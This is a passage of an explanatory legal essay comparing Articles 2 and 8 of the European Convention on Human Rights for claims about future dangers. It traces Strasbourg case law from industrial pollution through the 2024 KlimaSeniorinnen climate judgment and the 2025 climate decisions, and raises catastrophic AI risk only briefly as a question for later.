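# Article 8 as an alternative to Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights for claims about future risk, including catastrophic AI risk

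## What do Articles 2 and 8 protect, and why does it matter which one applies?

The European Convention on Human Rights is a treaty that binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe. Anyone who believes that one of those states has violated their Convention rights can bring a case against it before the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, after first seeking a remedy in the national courts. Article 2 protects the right to life, and Article 8 protects the right to respect for private and family life, home and correspondence. The Court has applied both articles to hazards such as rubbish tips, reservoirs and steelworks, although neither mentions pollution or dangerous industry. People who want a state to act against a danger usually invoke the two together.

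In many of these cases, the harm had already happened by the time the applicant went to the Court. In an anticipatory risk claim, the applicant complains that a state is failing to protect people from a serious harm that has not yet happened. When nobody has died, it is not obvious that such a complaint belongs under the right to life, and the Court has often decided these cases under Article 8 alone, as it did in its 2024 climate judgment against Switzerland.

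### The text of the two articles

Article 2 requires the law to protect everyone's right to life and then forbids intentional killing. Apart from an old exception for the death penalty, which later protocols have abolished for nearly all members, its exceptions all concern the use of force. A death does not breach the article if it results from force that was "absolutely necessary" to defend someone from unlawful violence, to make a lawful arrest or prevent an escape, or to put down a riot or insurrection. Nothing in that list lets a government weigh lives against jobs or growth. Governments cannot suspend the article in peacetime either, as the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) points out. (The Court's Registry writes these guides to the case law; they do not bind the judges.)

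Article 8, unlike Article 2, has a general clause that allows interference with the right it protects. Under its second paragraph, a public authority may interfere if the interference has a basis in law and is "necessary in a democratic society" for national security, public safety, the economic well-being of the country, the prevention of disorder or crime, the protection of health or morals, or the protection of other people's rights. For industrial hazards, the important purpose is economic well-being. A government that licenses an airport can openly argue that the country's need for it justifies the noise over some people's houses, and the Court then has to decide whether the burden on those people is fair.

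### Duties to act

The second paragraph of Article 8 covers the state's own actions. Many dangers come from private firms, however, and the complaint is then that the state did too little about them. Such a complaint concerns a positive obligation, which is a state's duty to act to protect a right, as opposed to its duty not to violate that right.

The Court has found positive obligations in both articles, and in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), a judgment about the illegal dumping and burning of toxic waste in Campania, it repeated that these obligations "largely overlap" for dangerous activities. Article 2 requires the state to provide a regulatory framework and, in some circumstances, to take preventive operational measures, meaning practical steps to protect people from a specific danger. The Court has largely applied the same principles under Article 8, and it restated them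 in *Case of Verein Klimaseniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the climate judgment mentioned above. The central principle is the framework duty, which requires states to adopt and enforce laws and supervision suited to the risks of an activity. The rules must cover licensing, setting-up, operation, security and supervision, and authorities must apply them in practice and in good time.

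This overlap makes the two articles less different in practice than their texts suggest. When someone complains under Article 8 that the authorities failed to act, the Court asks whether the authorities struck a fair balance between the interests of the individual and the community. The aims listed in the article's second paragraph are relevant to that balance. Article 2 has no such list, but the Court still refuses to place "an impossible or disproportionate burden" on the authorities and takes account of the choices they have to make about priorities and resources.

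It also leaves states a margin of appreciation, or latitude in deciding how to meet their obligations. This margin is normally wide in environmental cases under Article 8. The Court's *Cannavacciuolo* judgment recognises a wide margin under Article 2 as well, at least over the choice of means in "difficult social and technical spheres". The judges look at whether the government acted with due diligence and considered the competing interests, rather than working out exactly what it should have done.

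Although the duties under the two articles are similar, the choice between them matters, partly because of the general clause in Article 8 and partly because of a question that arises before the court considers what the state should have done.

### The order in which the Court works

The Court considers a case's admissibility, applicability and merits, roughly in that order. The admissibility conditions include having used the available national remedies, having applied in time (now within four months of the final national decision) and having victim status. A Convention article is applicable if the facts fall within it. If they do not, the complaint under that article is inadmissible, and the Court does not reach the merits, where it would decide whether the state breached the article.

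In practice, the Court sometimes examines victim status on its own, sometimes with applicability and sometimes with the merits. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* it examined victim status and applicability together, because largely the same facts determine whether someone is a victim of climate change and whether their complaint falls within Article 8.

The applicant's choice of article does not bind the Court. A Romanian driver, Nicolae Virgiliu Tănase, complained under Articles 3, 6 and 13, which concern ill-treatment, fair trial and effective remedies. The Grand Chamber, the seventeen-judge panel that hears the most important cases, also examined Articles 2 and 8. The Court can likewise decide a complaint under one article when the applicant brought it under two.

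Victim status is the condition that causes the most trouble for anticipatory claims. The alleged violation must affect an individual applicant personally or, exceptionally, threaten to do so. The Convention does not allow an actio popularis, a complaint brought in the general interest by someone who is not personally affected, so believing that a national law contravenes the Convention is not enough. Relatives of a direct victim can sometimes qualify as victims. An association can sometimes bring a claim on behalf of affected people, but the Court treats this as a separate matter of standing (locus standi) because an association cannot itself suffer harm to health.

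*KlimaSeniorinnen* starts from a rule that makes it hard to bring a claim about a future violation. In theory, the Court can examine a violation only after it has occurred, and it makes exceptions only in "highly exceptional circumstances". The applicant then needs "reasonable and convincing evidence" that a violation affecting him or her personally is likely; suspicion or conjecture is not enough. The Court describes its function as "reactive rather than proactive". It also confines states' legal obligations to people who are alive now and within their jurisdiction, so future generations cannot count as victims, even though they may be much worse affected.

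All of this applies under both articles. The threshold for the danger itself is where they differ.

### When Article 2 applies to people who are still alive

Article 2 can apply even when the victim survives. The leading case on accident survivors is Tănase's. In 2004 a vehicle hit his car and pushed it into a parked one, leaving him with a serious physical disability. Prosecutors eventually dropped the criminal investigation, and he complained to the European Court of Human Rights about how they had conducted it.

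In *Nicolae Virgiliu Tănase v. Romania* (2019, paras 140–141), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights said that Article 2 covers an accident or alleged negligence that the applicant has survived if either the activity was dangerous by its very nature and put the applicant's life at "real and imminent risk", or the injuries were seriously life-threatening. The less evident the risk from the activity, the graver the injuries have to be, particularly where detailed rules govern a risky private activity and nobody disputes that the rules are adequate. The Court did not need to decide whether driving is a particularly dangerous activity, because Tănase's injuries had seemed serious enough at the time to threaten his life. It therefore applied Article 2, but found by thirteen votes to four that Romania had not breached it.

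The Court found that Article 8 did not apply because the accident did not engage Tănase's private life. He had chosen to drive on a public road, where traffic rules reduced the risk, and nobody had meant to hurt him. So Article 8 is not simply a broader version of Article 2 that covers every claim Article 2 does not.

A person who has suffered no injury can rely only on the danger of the activity, and the claim then depends on whether that danger is "real and imminent". (The European Court of Human Rights' *Case-law overview* for 2019 quotes the test as "real or imminent", but the Registry's summary of the judgment and its later guide both have "and". The difference matters because a danger can be real but decades away.) According to *Cannavacciuolo*, a real risk is a "serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat to life", while imminence involves both physical closeness and closeness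 in time. The Court adds that it may be impossible to devise a general rule.

The Court's guide lists several cases in which the Court examined the merits although the threatened harm had not materialised, including a complaint by people excluded from a witness protection programme. In Campania, the Court accepted that the risk was imminent because the applicants had lived for a considerable time in municipalities that the authorities had officially identified as polluted. A risk can therefore be "imminent" even if death is not expected within days. But in *Brincat and Others v. Malta* (2014), former shipyard workers who had been exposed to asbestos fell outside Article 2, because their current medical conditions were neither life-threatening nor an inevitable precursor of the cancer that asbestos can cause. It is hard to say exactly where the line runs between these two cases, since both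 involved long exposure to something that can kill years later.

A similar phrase, "real and immediate risk", comes from *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998) and applies when the police or other authorities may have to protect an identified person from a particular attacker. The question under *Osman* is whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of that risk and failed to take reasonable steps against it. The *Tănase* test is used to decide whether Article 2 applies at all to a dangerous activity or accident.

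### A plant that has not leaked

Suppose a factory at the edge of a town stores a large quantity of chlorine in tanks that have never leaked. A woman who lives 400 metres away complains that inspectors have known for years about corroded valves and done nothing. The national courts have rejected her complaint.

She first has to show that the danger affects her personally. She has a reasonable chance of doing so because she is 400 metres away and has an expert's map of where the gas would drift. A campaigner at the other end of the country who thinks the chlorine regulations are too lax would have no chance, because that claim would be an actio popularis, a claim brought on behalf of the general public.

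Because she has not been injured, she must prove a real and imminent risk to her life for Article 2 to apply. Storing chlorine is inherently dangerous, and the inspection reports may show that the threat is genuine and ascertainable. She lives close enough for the risk to be physically imminent, but closeness in time is harder to prove. If the valves have a one in 200 chance of failing in any given year, the danger is present every day but nobody can say when they will fail, and the Court has never fixed a probability at which such a danger becomes imminent. If the Court accepts that Article 2 applies, it will then ask whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of the threat, and whether they did all that could have been required of them to prevent her life from being avoidably put at risk.

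Under Article 8 she has to show that the danger is closely enough linked to her home or private life, and that it is much more serious than the ordinary hazards of living in a modern city. She does not have to prove a threat to her life. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Court confirmed that exposure to a serious environmental risk can sometimes be enough, before any harm has occurred. On the merits, the Court would look at the safety rules, their enforcement and how the authorities reached their decisions, including whether they had studied the risk in advance, whether residents could see the results and whether the authorities considered residents' views. The government would probably reply that the factory employs half the town and supplies the waterworks with disinfectant, which is a legitimate argument under Article 8.

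She would face similar problems of proof under either article. The Court usually requires proof "beyond reasonable doubt", but it accepts strong and consistent inferences, and it can be flexible where only the government holds the relevant information, as may be the case with the inspection files. A breach of national safety rules would help her case but would not be enough by itself.

On these facts, Article 8 looks easier to invoke than Article 2, because a serious danger close to the applicant's home is easier to prove than a real and imminent threat to her life. But she must be a victim under either article, and Article 8 can be inapplicable where Article 2 applies, as in *Tănase*. Relying on Article 8 may also put her at a disadvantage later, when the government argues that the country's economic interests outweigh hers.

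Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes death or disruption on a very large scale, through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Someone who complained that a state was failing to guard against it could not point to a particular hazardous site or measure how far they live from it. The question is whether Article 8 offers an easier route than Article 2 for claims about future dangers and, if so, whether it would help this applicant.

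## How did Article 8 come to cover dangers that had not yet caused harm?

The Court first found a breach of Article 8 over industrial pollution in *López Ostra v. Spain* (1994). Gregoria López Ostra lived twelve metres from a plant in Lorca that treated tannery waste, and its fumes and smells eventually drove her family to move. Her claim concerned existing harm rather than future risk. But the Court held that severe pollution can damage private and family life even if it does not seriously endanger anyone's health, so an applicant could win without proving an illness.

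The danger of an accident came into the case law with *Guerra and Others v. Italy* (1998). Forty women lived about a kilometre from a fertiliser factory at Manfredonia, where an explosion in 1976 had released arsenic compounds and put some 150 people in hospital. They complained that the authorities had never told them about the risks or what to do in another accident. The Court held that Article 8 applied because the factory's toxic emissions directly affected the women's private and family life. But it found a breach because the authorities had not given them the information they needed to decide whether to keep living in a town so exposed to an accident. Having found that breach, the Court said it did not need to examine Article 2.

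### Exposure without a proven injury

In *Guerra* the Court took no view on whether the factory threatened the women's lives, but it did take a view on the threat to life in the case of Nadezhda Fadeyeva. She lived in a council flat in the Russian steel city of Cherepovets, inside the 1,000-metre "sanitary security zone" around the Severstal steelworks, where pollution could exceed the normal limits and city-planning rules banned housing. Official figures for 1990–1999 put average dust levels in the zone at 1.6 to 1.9 times the legal maximum, and formaldehyde at 2 to 4.7 times. A Russian court had accepted in 1996 that she had a right to resettlement, but the municipality put her on the general waiting list at number 6820. She said the person at the top of that list had been waiting since 1968.

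Fadeyeva complained under Articles 2, 3 and 8. In its admissibility decision in *Fadeyeva v. Russia* (2003), the Court dealt with the right to life in two sentences. It found that she had not faced a "real and immediate risk" to her life or physical integrity, so her complaint raised no issue under Article 2 and fitted better under Article 8. The Court took this test from *Osman*, a case about a gunman, and did not explain why years of breathing formaldehyde did not meet it. But it did apply the test to the facts, and it rejected the Article 2 complaint as manifestly ill-founded, meaning too weak to go forward.

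The Court ruled unanimously in Fadeyeva's favour on her Article 8 complaint, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes in *Fadeyeva v Russia (re Severstal smelter)*. The Court reasoned in 2005 that even if nobody could measure the harm to her health, prolonged exposure had made her more vulnerable to disease.

The Court also found a violation of Article 8 in *Jugheli and Others v. Georgia* (2017). The applicants lived beside a thermal power station in Tbilisi that had no equipment to clean its emissions and operated under no effective regulations. The Court found the violation even assuming that the emissions had done them no measurable harm. In *Dzemyuk v. Ukraine* (2014), the local authorities had placed a cemetery 38 metres from the applicant's house, although national rules required 300 metres, and tests found E. coli in his well. Nobody established that the bacteria came from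 the graves or had made him ill. The Court treated the contamination and the blatant breach of the health rules as together confirming a serious environmental risk, and again found a violation of Article 8.

In all three of these cases, the applicants were already living with polluted air or water and only the injury was uncertain, so none was an anticipatory claim in the full sense.

### Two gold mines

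Residents of Bergama, in western Turkey, objected to a planned gold mine at nearby Ovacık whose dangers lay mostly in the future. The company wanted to leach the ore with sodium cyanide, and the Ministry of the Environment approved the plan in 1994. Some of the applicants lived 300 metres from the mine and one lived ten kilometres away. In 1997 Turkey's Supreme Administrative Court ruled against the permit. The soil was permeable, the area was prone to earthquakes and flooding, local people used the groundwater, and the risk of seepage might last twenty to fifty years.

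In *Taşkın and Others v. Turkey* (2004), the Turkish government argued that the risk from a mine was hypothetical. It said the risk was not "serious and imminent" because it might materialise only decades later, and that the mine had never caused an incident. The European Court of Human Rights nevertheless held that Article 8 applied. The Court reasoned that the article covers dangerous effects likely to reach the applicants if an environmental impact assessment has identified those effects and the link with private and family life is close enough. Without that rule, it said, the state's duty to take reasonable protective measures would be worthless.

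The Court relied on the findings of the Turkish court. It did not reply directly to the point about imminence, and it did not weigh the science for itself, although ten Turkish scientists had concluded in 1999 that new technology had removed the risks or brought them within acceptable limits.

Those findings also largely settled the merits. The authorities had taken ten months to order the mine's closure after the 1997 ruling. They later issued new permits after the prime minister intervened, and in 2002 the Council of Ministers allowed production to continue in an unpublished decision. The Court found a breach of Article 8 because the authorities had made the applicants' victory in the national courts useless, and it awarded them 3,000 euros each. *Taşkın* is therefore good authority that Article 8 can cover a danger that may be decades away, but weaker authority on what a state must do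 about such a danger when its own courts have not already ruled against the project.

The applicants had also invoked Article 2, and the Court had declared that complaint admissible, as its information note on *Taşkın and Others v. Turkey (dec.)* (2004) records. In the judgment, it declined to examine the complaint separately because it was in essence the same as the one under Article 8. The Court is unlikely to have thought the right to life irrelevant, since the Turkish judges had relied on it when they ruled against the permit.

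Vasile Tătar and his son Paul relied only on Article 2. They lived about 100 metres from part of another gold-extraction works that used cyanide, at Baia Mare in Romania, where a dam broke in January 2000 and released about 100,000 cubic metres of contaminated water. They complained that the extraction process itself put their lives at risk. In its admissibility decision, *Tatar and Tatar v. Romania* (2007), the Court moved the whole case to Article 8. It cited its power to decide how the law classifies the facts, along with several earlier judgments, but did not discuss how great the risk to life was.

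In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009, published in French by the Revue générale du droit), the Court went further than in *Taşkın* on evidence. No Romanian court or agency had clearly stated how dangerous the plant was, so the Court relied on the government's own environmental studies and on United Nations and European Union reports on the spill. One of the studies, from 1993, had warned that Romania had no experience of the method and that cyanide aerosols might cause respiratory disease if they spread to inhabited areas.

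Paul Tătar had asthma, and the applicants argued that the plant had made it worse. The Court was not persuaded, because scientists did not know what dose of cyanide aggravates asthma. It was willing in principle to rely on probabilities if the statistics were sufficient and convincing, but one hospital's figures showing a rise in respiratory disease did not meet that standard. The Tătars won anyway, because a serious and substantial risk to their health and well-being was enough to oblige the state to act. According to a summary by InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, the Court found that the authorities should have assessed the risks both when they granted the permit and after the accident, and that they had failed to protect the applicants.

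In *Tătar*, the Court also drew more openly on the precautionary principle than in any other case. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify delaying protection against serious harm. The Court quoted it from the 1992 Rio Declaration and referred to it in its reasoning. But the principle may have added little, because pollution near the applicants' home had already exceeded the legal limits after the spill, so the Court did not need precaution to find a serious risk. The Court left the principle out when it summarised the case three years later in *Hardy and Maile v. the United Kingdom* (2012).

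### The gas terminals at Milford Haven

From 2003, the authorities approved two terminals for liquefied natural gas at Milford Haven, a harbour town in Wales. There had been no accident there like the dam burst at Baia Mare, and no government had defied its own courts, as at Bergama. Alison Hardy and Rodney Maile lived in the town and belonged to a residents' group of about fifteen people called Safe Haven. They feared that a collision in the harbour might cause a tanker to lose a large quantity of gas, which could catch fire or explode. They did not claim that the terminals polluted anything or were dangerous in normal operation, and they accepted the regulator's assessment of the risks on shore.

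The applicants could cite a document from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace and industrial safety regulator. In 2003 the HSE had begun to examine what would happen if a tanker moored at the jetty had a major leak, and it reported that the gas could engulf Milford Haven or one of two neighbouring towns. It did not estimate how likely this was, partly because it lacked the data. Its statutory task covered the storage of the gas and its transfer to the shore, but not the risks from ships at the jetty or approaching it. The coastguard agency considered the port authority primarily responsible inside the harbour. The port authority, which according to the applicants had a commercial interest in the outcome, had simulated tanker movements in various winds and tides and was satisfied that they were safe. The applicants wanted a quantitative risk assessment, which would have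 set out a range of possible accidents and estimated the frequency of each, and they said there was no evidence that the port authority had done one.

They applied for judicial review too late, and the national courts refused to extend the deadline, although the Court of Appeal considered the safety argument and rejected it. Meanwhile, the gas began to arrive (UK Human Rights Blog, *Does a risk of an explosion engage Article 8?*, 2012).

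In Strasbourg, the government argued that Article 8 did not apply. It said the article covered severe pollution that was already occurring, or dangerous effects to which people were likely to be exposed. It argued that someone who complained of a possible accident had to show in detail that poor precautions had made the damage probable enough to amount to a violation, and that the probability here was "extremely small". The applicants replied that they could not show the level of risk because the authorities had not assessed it properly. They also said that Article 8 would be pointless if it applied only after an accident.

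The Court agreed with the applicants that Article 8 applied. It noted that the terminals had required environmental impact assessments, that the law put them in the top tier of major-accident hazards, that industry guidance discussed the risk of fire and explosion, and that the HSE thought a gas cloud could engulf the town. From these facts, the Court found that the "potential risks" were linked closely enough to the applicants' homes and private lives.

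These facts concern how bad an accident could be and how seriously regulators took this kind of installation, not how likely an accident was. The Court never answered the government's point that the chance was tiny. This is generous to applicants, because a danger with very large consequences can apparently qualify before anyone has estimated its probability. But the judges had official documents about two particular sites, and the applicants lived in the town that the gas might reach, so it would be a stretch to read the judgment as bringing every grave risk within Article 8.

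The applicants then lost on the merits. The Court allowed the United Kingdom a wide margin of appreciation and found that the country had extensive safety legislation, that the developers and authorities had carried out many studies, and that the national courts had considered the objections. In 2008 the applicants had instructed an expert, who identified gaps in the risk assessment, but the national proceedings ended before the expert's report was ready. The Court added that the report was only one view on a question that allowed for several.

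The Strasbourg judges did not review the case closely. The Court of Appeal judge who rejected the safety argument had mistakenly believed that the HSE had fully assessed a major leak from a ship tied up at the jetty. He or she later said that the mistake made no difference, partly because the HSE had assessed leaks on shore, and the shore was not obviously further from where people lived than the jetty was. The Strasbourg judges mentioned the mistake but did not pursue it. They found no "manifest error of appreciation" and therefore no breach. They also found no breach over access to information. The environmental statements were public, and the applicants had already used the national disclosure rules to obtain two further reports.

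Hardy and Maile had also relied on Article 2. Before considering any of the evidence, the Court stated in one sentence that Article 8 alone was the most appropriate article. It cited *Guerra*, the *Tătar* admissibility decision and judgments about smells, aircraft noise and a waste-treatment plant. The Court did not say that a gas explosion near a town poses no threat to life, and none of the decisions it cited supports that view.

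### One shipyard, two articles

In *Brincat*, the Maltese asbestos case, the Court had to decide where Article 2 stopped. The applicants' claims are easy to compare because they arose from the same shipyard, the same material and much the same failings by the state. One former worker, Mr Attard, had left the yard in 1974 and died in 2006, aged 61, of mesothelioma, a rare cancer associated with asbestos. His widow and children could rely on Article 2. His former colleagues, some of whom had worked there until the early 2000s, included John Mary Abela, who had been confined to bed for years and breathed from oxygen cylinders. The Court found that these men's conditions were not life-threatening, so it rejected their complaints under Article 2 and examined them under Article 8 instead.

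The Court then considered the two groups together. Malta knew or ought to have known of the danger from the early 1970s, but it legislated far too late and gave the workers inadequate masks. The Court found a breach of Article 2 for Attard's death and a breach of Article 8 for the others. The choice of article did not affect whether Malta was at fault. The compensation varied, but it seems to have followed the severity of each person's illness more than the article. Attard's family received 30,000 euros between them, Abela 12,000 and most of the others 9,000 each.

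One applicant, Mr Dyer, received 1,000. Of all the applicants' claims, his was the closest to an anticipatory one, because his medical tests showed no asbestos-related disease. When discussing national remedies, the Court remarked that he was at risk of suffering the same fate. It then found a breach of his Article 8 rights along with everyone else's, without explaining separately why exposure was enough when he was still healthy. Although he won, the Court gave too little reasoning to support a general rule about future harm.

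The Court also described its earlier case law in a slightly misleading way. It cited *López Ostra* and *Guerra* as cases where Article 8 had allowed it to examine complaints of this kind when the circumstances did not engage Article 2. Yet a few paragraphs earlier it had correctly recalled that in *Guerra* it merely found it unnecessary to examine Article 2, which left open whether that Article applied.

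### When the danger had already struck

The Court has applied Article 2 to hazards that had already led to disaster. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and the resulting landslide buried nearby slum dwellings, killing 39 people, including nine of the applicant's relatives. Experts had warned of the danger nearly two years earlier. According to the Court's factsheet *Environment and the ECHR*, the Court found that the authorities had let the tip open and operate without a coherent supervisory system, and that poor town planning had contributed to the accident. In *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008), mudslides struck the town of Tyrnauz after the authorities had failed to repair its defences or warn the residents. One applicant lost her husband, but Article 2 also covered applicants who had survived. The Court later explained in *Brincat* that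 this was because the catastrophe "left no doubt" about the threat to them.

*Kolyadenko and Others v. Russia* (2012) shows that a state can breach Article 2 even when no one has died. After very heavy rain in Vladivostok, a reservoir's operators released a large volume of water, which flooded the homes downstream. The applicants survived. The Court found a breach of Article 2 for the applicants whose lives the flood had endangered, and a breach of Article 8 because the flood had also damaged people's homes.

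These three cases differ from Milford Haven in that the danger had already caused harm, not in the number of people at risk. A burning gas cloud over a harbour town could kill more people than the flood in Vladivostok did. The Istanbul tip was just as dangerous in 1992 as it was the following year, but if a neighbour had brought a case then, relying on the experts' warning, the Court might well have examined the complaint under Article 8 alone, as it did in *Hardy and Maile*.

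Threats by a private person fit this pattern only partly. In *Hajduová v. Slovakia* (2010), the applicant's former husband had attacked her and threatened to kill her. A court convicted him and decided that he needed psychiatric treatment in hospital, but it failed to ensure that he was detained there, and the hospital released him. He then threatened her again but did not carry out the threats. The European Court of Human Rights found a breach of Article 8 because her well-founded fear was enough to affect her psychological integrity.

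So Article 8 again protected someone from violence that had not yet happened, and the Court did not find that Article 2 was inapplicable. But the Court treated the woman's fear, which she was already suffering, as a harm in itself. In *Hardy and Maile* it relied on what the gas might do to the town, not on how frightened the residents were. *Hajduová* therefore only weakly supports a claim about a future accident, except perhaps where the applicant can show that the danger is already affecting their mental health.

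### Where the Court rejected Article 2 and where it left it aside

The Court gave a reason for refusing to apply Article 2 in only two of these judgments and decisions. In *Fadeyeva* it found no real and immediate risk, though it barely explained why. In *Brincat* it found that the workers' medical conditions did not meet the Article 2 threshold.

In other cases the Court chose Article 8 for convenience. In *Guerra* and *Taşkın* it had already found a breach of Article 8, so ruling on Article 2 as well would have changed little. In the *Tătar* admissibility decision it set aside Article 2, the only article the applicants had relied on, but they later won under Article 8. The choice is harder to defend in *Hardy and Maile*, because the applicants lost and never learned whether the terminals engaged their right to life. They would probably have lost under Article 2 too, because the state's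 duties under the two articles overlap so much.

In *Hardy and Maile*, the Court called Article 8 the "most appropriate" article but did not find that the threat to life was too weak. A government could argue that the phrase implies such a finding, since it resembles one in *Fadeyeva*, where the Court said that Article 8 was the more appropriate place for the complaint. In *Fadeyeva*, however, the Court had first found that the risk was not real and immediate.

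Both reasoned refusals concern slow exposure to something that may cause disease. None of these cases contains a reasoned holding that the threat of a sudden disaster that had not yet happened fell outside Article 2.

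## Which article has the Court chosen in KlimaSeniorinnen and since?

Unlike the smelters, mines and gas terminals in the earlier cases, climate change has no single site. It has already begun to kill people and will get worse for decades. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, an association of more than 2,000 women living in Switzerland, with an average age of 73, complained to the Court that the country was doing too little to cut its greenhouse gas emissions. Four of its members, born between 1931 and 1942, also complained individually. They argued that heatwaves endangered older women in particular, and relied on both Article 2 and Article 8.

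### How the Grand Chamber read Article 2

The Court set out the principles for each article (paras 507–520) before applying either. For Article 2, it began with the *Tănase* test of a dangerous activity and a "real and imminent risk" to life.

The Court found the first half of that test met. It placed complaints about a state's failure to combat climate change among cases about activities that can by their very nature put a person's life at risk, as it had earlier done with waste tips and a reservoir. The applicants had cited scientific evidence that climate change increases mortality, and neither Switzerland nor the governments that intervened had given the Court a reason to doubt it. Studies attributed tens of thousands of premature deaths in Europe since 2000 to heatwaves. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, had found with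 high confidence that older adults were among those at highest risk.

The Court said that Article 2 could not operate in the abstract to protect the population from every possible harm, so the risk to life still had to be "real and imminent". But it added that Article 2 could cover complaints about climate inaction, "notably in circumstances such as those in the present case". It then adapted the test in two ways.

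First, the Court loosened the idea of imminence. Because the effects of climate change may become inevitable and irreversible, and are likely to grow more frequent and serious, the Court said the test may mean a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat to life with "an element of material and temporal proximity". The likely reason is that if people could complain only when the deaths were close, the emissions causing them would already be in the atmosphere. An "element" of proximity seems to be a lower requirement than imminence in the ordinary sense, although the Court did not say how many years away a danger may be.

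Second, the Court said that once an individual applicant has met the strict conditions for victim status in a climate case, it is possible to assume that "a serious risk of a significant decline" in their life expectancy also makes Article 2 applicable. An eighty-year-old woman who met those conditions and could prove that hotter summers were likely to shorten her life by several years would not have to identify the heatwave that might kill her.

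### Article 8 takes in threats to life

After restating the usual conditions for Article 8, the Court said that the article includes a right to effective protection by the state from serious adverse effects of climate change on people's "life, health, well-being and quality of life".

Life comes first in that list. By including it, the Court could leave Article 2 aside and still take the deaths into account.

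The Court had tied the applicability of Article 8 to the question of who may complain. Once it found that the Swiss association had standing to act for its members, it therefore needed almost no further reasoning to conclude that the association's complaint fell within Article 8.

### What the judgment decided, and what it left open

The four women lost under both articles because they were not victims. The Court accepted that heatwaves had affected their quality of life, but it did not find that any of them had a critical medical condition that adaptation measures could not relieve. It rejected their Article 2 complaints solely because they lacked victim status, without ruling on whether the danger to their lives was imminent.

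Only the association's complaint remained. In paragraph 536, the Court said that Article 8 "undoubtedly" applied to it, but that it was "more questionable" whether Switzerland's alleged shortcomings had consequences so life-threatening that Article 2 could apply too. The Court found it "unnecessary to analyse further" the threshold of Article 2. It chose to examine the complaint under Article 8 alone because the principles under the two articles are to a very large extent similar, and said it would consider both sets of principles in its reasoning. It then found a breach of Article 8.

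In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Court rejected the individual women's claims over victim status and expressed a doubt about the association's Article 2 claim without resolving it. Summaries of the judgment often say, wrongly, that the Court rejected the Article 2 claim because the risk was not imminent. The Court's phrase "more questionable" compares Article 2 with Article 8 and does not mean that Article 2 is inapplicable. The judgment is therefore not authority that climate change poses no real and imminent risk to life, nor that Article 2 applies, although applicants can make considerable use of its general principles.

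Oddly, the Court first said that Article 2 might extend to circumstances like these and then, 25 paragraphs later, doubted it. It had just accepted that climate change kills people, but it questioned whether Switzerland's *shortcomings* had life-threatening consequences. The reason may be that one small country's emissions are only remotely connected to any particular death. But they are just as remotely connected to any particular person's ill health, and the Court still applied Article 8.

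A better explanation may be that the only remaining applicant was an association. The adapted Article 2 test is about a person's life, and the shortcut begins with an individual who has victim status. No such individual remained once the four women were out of the case. An association has no life expectancy, and its standing does not depend on whether any of its members would qualify as a victim. To apply Article 2, the Court would have had to decide whose life had to be at risk, and how seriously, when an association complains on behalf of 2,000 people. It could avoid that question by using Article 8, although it did not give this as a reason.

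### Three short decisions in 2025

The first climate complaints tested against the new principles were weak. In *De Conto v. Italy and 32 Others* (2025), a woman born in 2000 complained of severe anxiety, which she linked to a violent storm in her region in October 2018 and to the prospect of a lifetime of warming. Her medical reports dated from 2016 and 2017, before the storm, and did not mention severe anxiety. The applicant in *Uricchio v. Italy and 31 Others* (2025), born in 2002, complained of allergies, breathing problems, and nightmares about a flood in Matera in 2019. She supplied extracts from a weather website and a press article, but no medical evidence.

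Both women relied on Articles 2 and 8 in a single general statement, and both lost under both articles on 7 May 2025. Völkerrechtsblog's *New ECtHR Climate Cases* (2025) notes that these were the first climate cases decided by a three-judge committee. On Article 2, the committee found nothing to show that the storm or the flood had endangered the applicant's life, contrasting her situation with the disasters in *Kolyadenko* and *Budayeva*, or that she had otherwise faced a sufficiently "real and imminent" risk. It declared the complaints incompatible *ratione personae*, meaning that the applicant was not someone entitled to bring them.

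In *Engels and Others v. Germany* (2025), nine young people challenged Germany's climate legislation, citing heatwaves, air pollution and ultraviolet radiation. Two of them lived by Lake Constance and were worried about toxic bacteria in the water, and one lived in Hamburg and feared floods. They also argued that if Germany used up its remaining carbon budget now, it would later have to restrict their freedoms radically, so the current law already interfered with those freedoms. This argument about the future suits Article 8 better than Article 2. A committee of three judges rejected the whole application in July without discussing that argument separately.

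The committee's reasoning differed from that in the two Italian cases. It rejected the Article 8 complaint because the applicants were not victims, but it rejected the Article 2 complaint *ratione materiae*, meaning that the facts fell outside the article. It found, in one sentence, that the applicants' submissions did not reveal a "real and imminent" risk to their lives.

*Engels* therefore contains the ruling that people wrongly attribute to *KlimaSeniorinnen*, but it is weak authority. The committee gave no reasons beyond the sentence itself, and it cited paragraph 536 of the Grand Chamber's judgment, which had left the point undecided. It also restated the test as a threat to the life "of a specific applicant", a phrase the Grand Chamber did not use. The phrase is a fair reading of a test that depends on a person's life expectancy, but it makes it even harder to see how an association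 could meet that test.

The different grounds of inadmissibility had little effect on these applicants, whose complaints would have failed on either one, but they might matter more to someone else. *De Conto* and *Uricchio* were decided on what two people had failed to prove, so a person with a serious heart condition and a good medical file could easily distinguish them. *Engels* also rested on what the applicants had submitted, which the committee described as general, although it sounds more like a ruling about the subject matter.

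### Norway's oil licences

*Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* (2025) was a stronger case. Two environmental organisations and six individuals complained that Norway had awarded ten petroleum exploration licences in the Barents Sea without properly assessing their effects on the climate. Several interveners wanted the Court to say more about the right to life. ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, argued that extracting fossil fuels was a "dangerous industrial activity" that engaged both articles. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions asked the Court to declare that exploring new areas was likely to expose people to "real" and "immediate" harm closely linked to the interests that Articles 2 and 8 protect.

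A Chamber of seven judges dealt with Article 2 in two paragraphs (284–285). It noted that the applicants had made the same complaints under both articles, that it applied largely the same principles to each, and that committees had recently rejected the Article 2 complaints in *De Conto*, *Uricchio* and *Engels*. Relying on its power to decide how to classify the facts in law, it then chose, "in the circumstances of the present case", to follow *KlimaSeniorinnen* and examine everything under Article 8, and found it unnecessary to examine Article 2 separately. The organisations lost on the merits, and the judgment became final in January 2026.

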